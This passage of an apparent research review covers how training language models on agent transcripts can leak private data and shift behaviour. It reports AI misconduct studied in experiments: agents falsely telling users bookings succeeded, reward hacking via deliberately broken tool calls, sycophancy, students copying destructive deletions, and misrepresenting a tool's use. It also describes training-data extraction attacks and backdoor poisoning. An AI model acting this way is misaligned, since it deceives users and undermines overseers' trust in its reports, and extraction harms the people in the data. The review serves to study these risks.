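A model may also produce a short match without having memorized it. According to Cooper, researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as evidence of memorization. A phone number is far shorter than that, and "asthma" is one common word. A model that completes "the downstairs neighbour suffers from" with "asthma" may not have memorized anything about this neighbour. To check, a tester would have to run the same prompts about people whose notes were never in the training data and compare the results.

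The standard test also assumes that the attacker has the exact text before the secret. The tenant and the plumber have the landlord's emails, but a stranger doesn't, so a high extraction rate can overstate what a stranger would find. The rate can also understate what a skilled attacker would find. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared the prefix method with more elaborate prompts and treated the prefix results as an approximate lower bound.

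### Phone numbers in the Enron emails

Much of this research uses emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company. A federal regulator released the emails during an investigation, without the employees' consent. The emails resemble those an agent finds in a mailbox.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 others that each contained a phone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the training set. The rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 emails in each group. The researchers then gave the models the text before each number and counted how often greedy decoding reproduced the number exactly.

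| Model | Email appeared once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The models assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct phone number than to a randomly chosen wrong one about nine times in ten. An attacker who can see these probabilities could therefore discard many wrong numbers without calling them.

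The rates in the table probably overstate the risk from training a large model on transcripts. Emails with target numbers made up nearly a quarter of the training examples, whereas a developer would mix the landlord's emails with vastly more text. The table also doesn't show how many numbers the models could produce before fine-tuning, and they may already have seen the Enron emails, which have been public for about two decades. If the same signature appeared earlier in a thread, a model could also have copied the number from the prompt.

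However, both models are tiny by current standards, and larger models tend to memorize more. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested older models on 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in their original training data. They recovered 19.8 percent from a model with 125 million parameters and 70.6 percent from a related one with 6 billion. The test uses passages selected to be fairly easy to extract, so the increase with model size is more informative than the percentages themselves.

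### People who appear in many transcripts

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicate files before training. This works for an identical email that appears in several sessions, but it does much less for a person who appears in many different sessions.

Suppose a landlord lets forty flats, and ten of the tenants use agents from the same developer. One tenant writes about damp, another about a broken boiler and a third about a deposit. No two transcripts match, so a program that removes duplicates keeps them all, and every one contains the landlord's name, phone number and bank details. Most contain them several times, because email replies usually quote earlier messages, including the signature.

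Al Sahili and colleagues call a string *k*-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. This count includes every example that contains the string, whatever else the example contains, so the landlord's phone number appears in ten examples even if the developer has removed every duplicate file.

The way a developer splits a session into training examples can create more copies. In the tenant's session, three successive prompts contained the email thread because each request repeated the history so far. If each request becomes a separate training example, the thread appears in three examples of different lengths. A deduplication program that looks only for identical files would keep all three.

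Someone who writes to many households, such as a letting agent or a plumber, is likely to appear in far more transcripts than the neighbour, whose note might be in only one. It is uncertain how much this raises the risk, because Al Sahili and colleagues repeated identical emails rather than one person's details in different texts.

Szep and colleagues came closer to the second situation by fine-tuning a model on 26,306 German hospital reports. They compared how often each name appeared in the reports with how often they could extract it from the model. Frequency explained less than 24 percent of the variation. Names in the reports' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made it learn much faster. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and the task matter more than frequency. If so, a phone number that the agent has to use in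 every letter might be at greater risk than one at the bottom of a quoted email.

### What loss masking prevents

Developers usually leave tool output out of what an agent learns to predict. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which describes a model trained on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use, gives the formula. Let $z$ be the whole transcript and $A$ the positions of the tokens that the agent wrote. Training then minimises the average, over all the transcripts, of

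$$-\sum_{i \in A} \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $z_i$ given the tokens before it. The sum grows when the model assigns a low probability to something the agent wrote. The neighbour's note adds no terms to the sum, so training does not directly push the model to reproduce it. But the note is part of $z_{<i}$ for every later token, so it affects how the weights change.

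Developers mask tool output during training mainly to improve the model, not to protect privacy. A model has no control over what a tool returns, so rewarding or penalising it for that text teaches it nothing useful, according to the training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026). The guide warns that masking is easy to get wrong and recommends automatic checks that the mask is as long as the transcript and leaves at least some tokens to learn from. Those checks would not catch a mask of the right length that labels a doctor's note returned by a tool as the agent's own words.

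Even a correct mask covers only some of the places where the diagnosis might appear.

| Where the diagnosis appears | Does the model learn to predict it? |
|---|---|
| The note returned by the tool | No |
| The agent's reasoning about the note | Yes, if the developer trains on the reasoning |
| A search that the agent runs for advice on damp and asthma | Yes |
| The letter, which quotes the note | Yes |
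| Any of these, in continued pre-training on raw transcripts | Yes, unless the developer adds a mask there too |

It is less clear whether a model can leak text that appeared only in its training inputs. In the hospital study, the names appeared in the reports given to the models but not in the answers they were trained to produce. Szep and colleagues then supplied the 50 tokens before each name, plus its first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but both totals included only 15 different names.

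Results for larger models were mixed. After fine-tuning, correct completions fell from 83 to 48 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 90 to 70 on Gemma 3 12B. Since the hospital's records were private, the models' correct answers before fine-tuning were presumably guesses at common names. The study gives reason not to assume that input-only text is safe, but it doesn't show that such text leaks consistently.

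### When the agent repeats what it read

Masking the neighbour's note seems not to help when the letter quotes it, because the model still learns to predict the letter. An experiment by OpenAI researchers, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the danger depends on whether the note is still in the model's context during training. The researchers put invented secrets, known as canaries, in fine-tuning data. Each canary was a random code in the answer that the model was trained to predict.

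In some training runs, the code also appeared in the input, as the note does when the agent quotes it. In others, the researchers had removed it from the input, so the model could learn it only by memorizing it. They then tested whether both kinds of model could recall the code without seeing it.

They measured recall with a score called exposure. They ranked all $N$ candidate codes by the probability the model gave them, and if the true code came in place $r$, its exposure was

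$$\log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A model that ranks the true code first scores 13.29, while random guessing gives a median score of about 1.

OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model learned to sort bank customers' queries, with the codes presented as reference numbers. Median exposure stayed below 1.2, hardly better than guessing, even after 64 repetitions when the codes were visible to the model during training, but it reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when they were hidden.

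In another test, closer to an agent's work, a model learned to look at a screenshot and type a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP into a field. Median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 repetitions when the code was visible in the screenshot, but reached the maximum of 14.29 after four repetitions when the code was blacked out.

The models that could see the codes had learned to copy codes from the input. When the input contained a different code, the bank model copied it every time and the screenshot model copied it 91.2 percent of the time. By analogy, training on a letter that quotes the neighbour's note might mainly teach a model to quote from notes, if the note is still in the training example.

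A filter could remove that protection. Anthropic, for instance, excludes raw connector content from training but may use text copied into the conversation. If a developer deletes the doctor's note from an example and keeps the letter that quotes it, the model has to predict the diagnosis without seeing where it came from. In the experiment, that was the condition that produced strong memorization. Developers don't publish how they assemble training examples, so it is unclear whether this happens. A developer could remove the same details from the letter. Keeping the note as masked context might also work, but the developer would then be using content it had promised to exclude.

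Besides copying text, agents also summarise it, translate it and draw conclusions from it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the codes in a disguised form, such as binary, exposure was generally between its levels in the visible and hidden conditions. The same might be true when an agent infers from several messages that a neighbour is pregnant, since no message states this directly. However, the researchers caution that facts about people may not behave like random codes.

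They also found that the same secret could look safe or unsafe depending on the rest of the training. In the screenshot task, adding other, more frequent codes raised the median exposure of codes shown only once from 4.11 to 6.99. In one set of runs, moving a code from the beginning to the end of training raised its median exposure from 3.68 to 13.29, but the effect reversed when the learning rate declined over time. A developer that plants a few secrets and fails to recover them has therefore learned little about whether the model could reveal the landlord's phone number. The researchers also tried a limited range of prompts, so a determined attacker might recover more.

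### Later training can bring old data back

A model usually goes through several stages of training, so the results of a leak test after one stage may not apply to the finished model. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) started with three chat models that had already memorized some Enron email addresses. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions, such as when a little-known person was born. The models received a high reward for a correct answer and a low one otherwise. None of the questions involved email addresses.

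Before and after this training, the researchers asked the models for the email addresses of 200 real Enron employees, using five wordings of the question and collecting ten answers to each. They excluded addresses that followed an obvious pattern, such as first name, dot, surname. Without naming anyone, they also asked the models to list any Enron addresses.

| Model | Parameters | Of 200 addresses, before | After | Listed unprompted, before | After |
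|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The largest model gave 74 correct addresses, up from 31. It was no less likely to refuse than before, and the other two models were only slightly less likely to, so a loss of caution doesn't seem to explain the results. Scores on a short general-knowledge test also stayed about the same. A developer that checked only refusals and general ability before a release would have missed the change.

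To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also asked about 100 invented employees with invented addresses. The models never produced any of these addresses, which is good evidence that they weren't just making up more addresses. The control is imperfect, though, because the invented addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number, which may be harder to guess than a real address based on a nickname.

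The researchers acknowledge that they tested one collection of emails and one kind of personal data, in English, from one American company. They counted only exact matches. The models came from different families and had different training data, so size may not be the reason the largest one leaked most. The table shows each model at the checkpoint where extraction worked best. Since the study compares each model only with an earlier version of itself, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse than other kinds of further training.

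Other evidence suggests that the effect is not limited to reinforcement learning. Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning on new data can reveal what a model memorized earlier. Some of his colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and recovered passages from *New York Times* articles that the company had used in earlier training. Fine-tuning had weakened the training that normally stops the chatbot from reciting articles it had already memorized.

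But Cooper mainly warns against exaggerating such results. He criticises a study, which Mireshghallah co-wrote, that reported recovering up to 85–90 percent of some copyrighted books from fine-tuned models. The study counted matches as short as five words, pooled them from a hundred attempts per passage, and gave the models detailed summaries of the passages they were meant to recall. A capable model could produce many such matches from the summary alone. Cooper accepts that some of the longer passages really were extracted, but says the study needed to run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained.

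These objections apply less to the Enron study. An email address is short, but the study includes invented employees as a control, and its request for a list gives the models no names to build addresses from.

A developer that trains on transcripts should therefore test for leaks after the last stage of training and again after each update. Cursor can retrain its coding model several times a day, so it would have to test very often. A developer may also need to test what happens when customers fine-tune the model themselves. A customer who fine-tunes on trivia could unintentionally make the landlord's phone number easier to extract, even without having seen the emails.

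### Filling in the blanks

Most language models write from left to right, so testers give them the beginning of a text and ask for the rest. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. An attacker can therefore give them the end of a text and ask for the beginning.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Given only the response, LLaDA reproduced the exact prompt in 3.36 percent of cases and Dream in 1.78 percent. In the usual direction, given only the prompt, both reproduced the exact response in slightly more than 10 percent of cases.

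In a transcript, the text before the agent's letter includes the landlord's emails and the neighbour's note. Someone who received the letter could try to reconstruct them from it. However, Wang and Asokan trained the models to predict the prompts as well as the responses, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer had masked the tool output. They also tested only prompts of up to 100 tokens, and a thread of fourteen emails is much longer.

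They also fine-tuned the same models on 10,000 Enron emails and imagined an attacker who had obtained a redacted copy of the emails, perhaps through a court-ordered release. The attacker asks the model to fill in each blank. LLaDA restored 40.5 percent of the email addresses and 28.9 percent of the phone numbers exactly, up from 1.4 and 0.3 percent before fine-tuning. Dream restored 10.8 percent of the addresses and 35.8 percent of the phone numbers.

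Something similar could happen if a company trained a model on original transcripts and someone later published a redacted version. The redacted version would look harmless, but it would give an attacker the exact text around each missing name.

Ordinary left-to-right models can also reproduce the addresses. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, produced 35.9 percent of them from the preceding text alone, and about 50 percent when the researchers sampled 16 candidates and used the text after the blank to choose among them.

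Wang and Asokan then gave LLaDA a further round of training on general instructions. It became worse at recovering email addresses but remained about as good at recovering phone numbers. So further training can also make old data harder to extract, and developers can't assume either effect.

### Weights and memory stores

An agent can mention the neighbour's asthma months later even if the model has not memorized it. Many agents save notes in a separate store, search it when they receive a new request, and add the relevant notes to the prompt, where the model reads them. Instinct's summary of emails from a disconnected account apparently came from stored copies in this way, and the 53 leaked ChatGPT images came from files, not from a model's weights.

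Whether an answer came from the agent's memory store or the model's weights matters because a developer can delete a stored note but cannot easily delete something from the weights. A store also normally serves one user's agent, whereas the same weights may serve every customer. To find the source, a tester could ask the same question from a new account with an empty store. If the agent no longer gives the answer, it probably came from the original account's store.

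In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in users' past conversations and tried to make agents reveal them. The researchers recovered about 70 percent of the codes when the agents stored the conversations in full, and slightly less than 30 percent when the agents stored only a list of key facts. The agents that stored only key facts were almost as good at answering ordinary questions about their users.

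The researchers then deleted the codes from the original conversations in 50 of the test cases. When they left the key facts alone, they could still recover about 20 percent of the codes, no fewer than before the deletion. Rewriting, deleting or redacting the derived notes as well reduced this to zero.

Random codes are easy to protect this way because there is little reason to include them in a summary. A list of key facts from the tenant's session would very likely include the asthma, because it supports the claim. The researchers also note that real requests concern facts an agent can reword, and a search for the exact text would miss the reworded versions.

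### The missing test on real transcripts

Some researchers are starting to study data that more closely resembles agent transcripts. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) considers a company that fine-tunes a model on a small private data set, and an attacker who tries to recover details about a user in that data. In a transcript of an agent reading a mailbox, however, most of the people are not users, and most of their details appear in tool output.

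Outsiders could already run a direct test for coding agents. SWE-chat contains thousands of real sessions, including what the tools returned. A researcher could fine-tune an open model on half of the projects and then try to extract email addresses and other details that appear only in tool output. Trying the same extraction on the other half would show how much the model could guess or already knew, since many of the details were already public. Running the experiment with and without loss masking would show how much masking reduces extraction. The researcher could then train the model further on unrelated questions and check whether the details can still be extracted.

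Only developers have the transcripts of agents working in mailboxes and the models trained on them. They could test these models without searching for real people's secrets by creating test accounts, filling the mailboxes with messages from invented landlords and neighbours, and letting an agent work on them. Some of the invented people should appear in one account and others in many. Developers would put the resulting transcripts through their normal filters and training, keep a matching set out of training as a control, and then ask the finished model for the phone numbers of the invented people in both sets.

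## Evidence on whether such training changes how models behave

A model may have learned a habit from the tenant's session, such as opening every file in a shared folder, even if nobody can extract the neighbour's diagnosis from the model. That habit would affect people whose messages are in other users' mailboxes, including people whose data never entered a training set.

Training on agent transcripts could make models less careful with other people's data in several ways. Training may reward whatever users like, carelessness in one kind of task may spread to others, outsiders may plant text in transcripts, and an earlier model's habits may survive filtering. But real sessions could also teach models to be more careful, and developers already use them in safety tests. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on real mailbox transcripts and measures how its behaviour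 changes, so the evidence comes from other kinds of data.

### Feedback from only one side

If the tenant likes the letter, they may click thumbs-up or send it unchanged. The landlord and the neighbour cannot rate the session. If searching the whole mailbox turns up a useful email slightly more often than opening only the landlord's thread, training on users' reactions would favour the wider search, because the reward reflects the better letter but not the effect on everyone else whose mail the agent read. In PrivacyPeek, models that completed more tasks tended to collect more unneeded data, though the benchmark does not show that user feedback was the cause.

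Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users who see only part of its work. They trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked the agent to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The users could not see the tool call, and they tended to give bad feedback when the agent admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

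In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and only 2 percent of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not change. An agent might similarly learn to search widely only for users who reward it, and averaging over all sessions would hide most of the problem.

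Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the agent in the booking task from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

These results are good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit what raters don't see. They are weaker evidence about over-collection, because the users were simulated, the harm fell on the people giving the feedback, and the experiments did not measure how much the agent read.

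OpenAI had a similar problem with real users after it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several changes went out at once, the case does not show how much the clicks contributed.

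Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The same checks would be even less likely to catch over-collection, since trial users have little reason to dislike an agent that reads too much of someone else's mail.

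While training Composer on live sessions, Cursor found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer intended. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulation, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. The argument is reasonable for code, because users notice when it doesn't work, but the landlord can't report a problem with a session they don't know about.

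### When conduct in one task spreads to others

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. Other researchers have since produced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

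Results for reward hacking are more mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also became more misaligned in other tests. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misalignment. But in an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers in the main test. The researchers still found that reward hacking caused some misaligned behaviours, and that an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active. It is therefore unclear whether Composer's two hacks affected its behaviour elsewhere.

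Researchers have rarely included privacy in this work. Domingues and colleagues mention earlier findings that models trained on insecure code tend to violate privacy. Their own benchmark applies the same tests to eight models and thirteen training sets. It tracks eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, but not privacy violations. They also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways, so the overall rate could miss a change in how a model handles other people's data.

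Over-collection also differs from insecure code in that it often looks like good work. The tenant asked for help, and the agent found useful documents. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such helpful conduct makes a model worse at judging what it may share. They used a language model to write 3,000 office tasks, each with two equally effective responses. In one, the assistant asks before using information from other places, such as emails, files or logs. In the other, it decides which available information is relevant and uses it without asking. Neither set of responses contains an explicit privacy violation.

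The researchers fine-tuned six models on each set and tested them on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios in which the model has to choose whether to share something. They measured the relative change in accuracy,

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{ft}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{ft}}$ are the shares of scenarios in which the model made the appropriate choice before and after fine-tuning. A model that falls from 90 to 27 percent, for example, has dropped by 70 percent. Models trained on the assistant that didn't ask dropped by an average of 70.2 percent, whereas those trained on the assistant that asked first dropped by less than 1.5 percent. Because both sets contained the same tasks, fine-tuning in itself does not explain the difference.

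Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on existing datasets, some of which they modified. The table shows the relative change in PrivacyLens accuracy, in percent.

| Training data | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | −20.4 | −24.3 |
| The same, with invented demographic details about users | −22.1 | −33.3 |
| The same, with invented demographic and financial details | −24.2 | −28.5 |
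| Customer support conversations | −18.9 | −17.1 |
| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | −18.8 | −20.2 |

Training on school mathematics problems had almost no effect. The rows with invented details are the most relevant to transcripts, because the personal data was irrelevant to the conversation, like the name of the visitor's laptop in the tenant's session, and the assistant never misused it. But the added harm was modest, and on GPT-4o mini it was smaller with financial details than without them. The last row suggests that training on coding sessions could also weaken privacy norms, even if the sessions contain no conversations about people.

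A developer could easily miss these changes, because the models trained on emotional and customer support conversations scored within 2 percent of their original results on a test of harmful agent tasks, and their general knowledge did not decline.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found a similar effect with advice. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers in which sharing or keeping data is appropriate, such as giving research data to other scientists. They then asked the models about situations that call for more care, such as handling the data of a mobile app's users. Before the training, 0.2 to 2.4 percent of answers were misaligned, depending on the model. Afterward, 11.9 to 31.2 percent were. Scores on general alignment tests barely changed. Adding up to 4,000 general safety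 examples to the training data did not reliably help, but adding good answers about user privacy did.

An agent could make the same mistake with folders. The tenant's neighbours had put evidence in the shared folder for one another to read, so opening its files was arguably fine. A model trained on many such sessions might open everything in a folder that someone had shared for a much narrower purpose.

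Both studies used small training sets made up largely or entirely of the material being tested, whereas a developer would mix transcripts with much more data of other kinds. Mixing helps, but perhaps not enough. When Goel and colleagues took half of the examples from the assistant that asks first, GPT-4o mini still dropped by 65 percent, compared with 98.1 percent without those examples. Both studies tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models that are now at least a year old, and measured what a model shares or recommends rather than how much it reads. Even so, they are probably the best evidence that ordinary sessions could make an agent less careful, because their training examples contained nothing that a filter for bad behaviour would remove.

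### Text that outsiders plant

Anyone who knows the tenant's email address can put text into the tenant's transcripts by sending a message. If the developer trains on mailbox sessions, some of that text could influence the next model. An attacker might try to create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so they probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

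Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. One hundred documents were not enough at any size. The largest models needed no more malicious documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

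Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. If a fixed number of malicious examples is enough, larger datasets offer much less protection. The number of malicious examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning experiments.

Two other results are more relevant to agents. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false claims to everyone. Goel and colleagues showed that a backdoor can make a model leak more private information when a trigger is present, while it behaves normally otherwise.

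Still, someone who emails the tenant has much less control than the attackers in these experiments. The email reaches the training data only if the agent opens it, the session is eligible for training, and the developer selects that session. If the developer masks tool output, the model does not learn to predict the email, so the sender would have to influence what the agent writes or does in response. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write whole training examples. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Their largest model is small by current standards, and a backdoor that made an agent forward private mail might need more examples than one that produces gibberish.

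The commitments the Irish regulator obtained should largely close this route, because a developer that leaves private messages out of training also leaves out whatever strangers have written in them.

### Habits that survive filtering

Filters for personal data mostly look for names, numbers and other details, but an agent's habits are in its tool calls. If an agent searched the whole mailbox when it needed only one thread, the search command stays in the transcript after the developer has masked every name, and a model trained on that transcript learns to imitate it. A developer could find such commands by looking for them, but a habit that leaves no visible sign in the data would be harder to deal with.

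Researchers have shown that this can happen, and call it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Sometimes the student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

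The original researchers found this transfer mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this condition with two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, when an OLMo teacher's output favored cats, its Qwen student named cats in 1.2 percent of answers, compared with 2.0 percent before training.

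Developers might often meet this condition. Cursor, for instance, trains Composer on sessions from a version of the same model that is only hours old. But a developer may also use old transcripts to train a model with a new base, which would make hidden traits less likely to carry over.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile even when the models share a base. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

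$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, the rank $r$ sets how narrow they are, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50.4 percent of answers when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9 percent without it. Before training, the figure was 8.9 percent.

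Other work from 2026 suggests that more than simple preferences can pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent after it trained on data unrelated to counting. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed on a preference through a judge model's scores during reinforcement learning, but detected no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models. Transfer through scores matters for transcripts because developers can use models to grade sessions. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), outsiders can no longer repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's models because the fine-tuning service those experiments used is no longer available.

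Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the effect in agents. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then produced 400 records of harmless tasks, such as listing directories. The researchers used 25 word patterns to discard every record that mentioned deletion, then trained a student model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model.

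The results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent. Part of the increase came from training on this kind of record, regardless of the teacher's habits. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate before acting, that effect disappeared but the teacher's influence remained. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of these sessions, compared with 6.4 percent for the untrained model. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so it is unclear whether the student would also pick up the habit under full fine-tuning.

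In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented agent sessions, some of which included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. The table shows how often the resulting models leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

| Training data | Leaked |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
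| A public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless sessions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless sessions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Sessions with harmful actions, after removing those actions | 24.6% |
| Sessions with harmful actions | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. The increase to 15.5 percent with harmless sessions suggests that even ordinary agent training can weaken a model's caution, but that effect doesn't explain the further rise to 24.6 percent. The sessions came from Gemini and the student was a Llama model, so the two apparently didn't need to share a base model. Dang and colleagues also found an average increase when they trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's records. A shared base may matter less for natural language than for numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which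 ordinary text passed a trait between models with different architectures.

Dixit acknowledges that the leak test used a single prompt, that the study covered only one student model, and that the sessions, unlike most real ones, contained no written reasoning. In both agent studies, the researchers deliberately gave the source model a bad habit or told it to misbehave, whereas agents in real use mostly try to do what their users ask. No one appears to have tested whether a tendency to read too much survives filtering.

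### What real sessions could improve

Real sessions can also contain good examples of how to handle other people's information. The tenant might tell the agent to leave the neighbour's name out of the letter, or reject a draft that mentions the landlord's divorce. A model trained on such corrections could be more careful in similar disputes.

Goel and colleagues found that models trained on an assistant that asks first kept nearly all of their original accuracy, and Bakman and colleagues could largely prevent the harm in their experiment with well-chosen examples. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains agents on people's judgements about which details are appropriate to share, and argues that earlier training methods relied too much on automated substitutes for those judgements. *PrivAct* (2026) also uses preference training to make models respect context, and notes that relatively little research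 has attempted this. It warns that a model that reasons well about privacy doesn't necessarily act accordingly.

So the conduct in a session may matter more than whether the session is real. People can also judge what is appropriate in an invented mailbox, which would avoid using the landlord's emails. Another problem with real corrections is that they come from the user. The tenant has a strong interest in keeping their own secrets out of the letter, but less in protecting the landlord's.

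The case for using real data is stronger for safety testing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last answer from recent ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write another. OpenAI then counts how often the new answers contain unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools. It used about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed their data to be used to improve models, after automatically removing account identifiers and other identifying details.

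One advantage is that models are less likely to recognise the test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled as evaluations 5.4 percent of the real ones, 5.1 percent of the simulated ones and almost all of the tasks from traditional benchmarks. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be less likely to pass this one.

The method also predicted fairly well how models would behave after release. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a problem occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the method was more accurate than a simple forecast that reused the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate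 than OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all 4. The method would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. It cannot reliably measure problems that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

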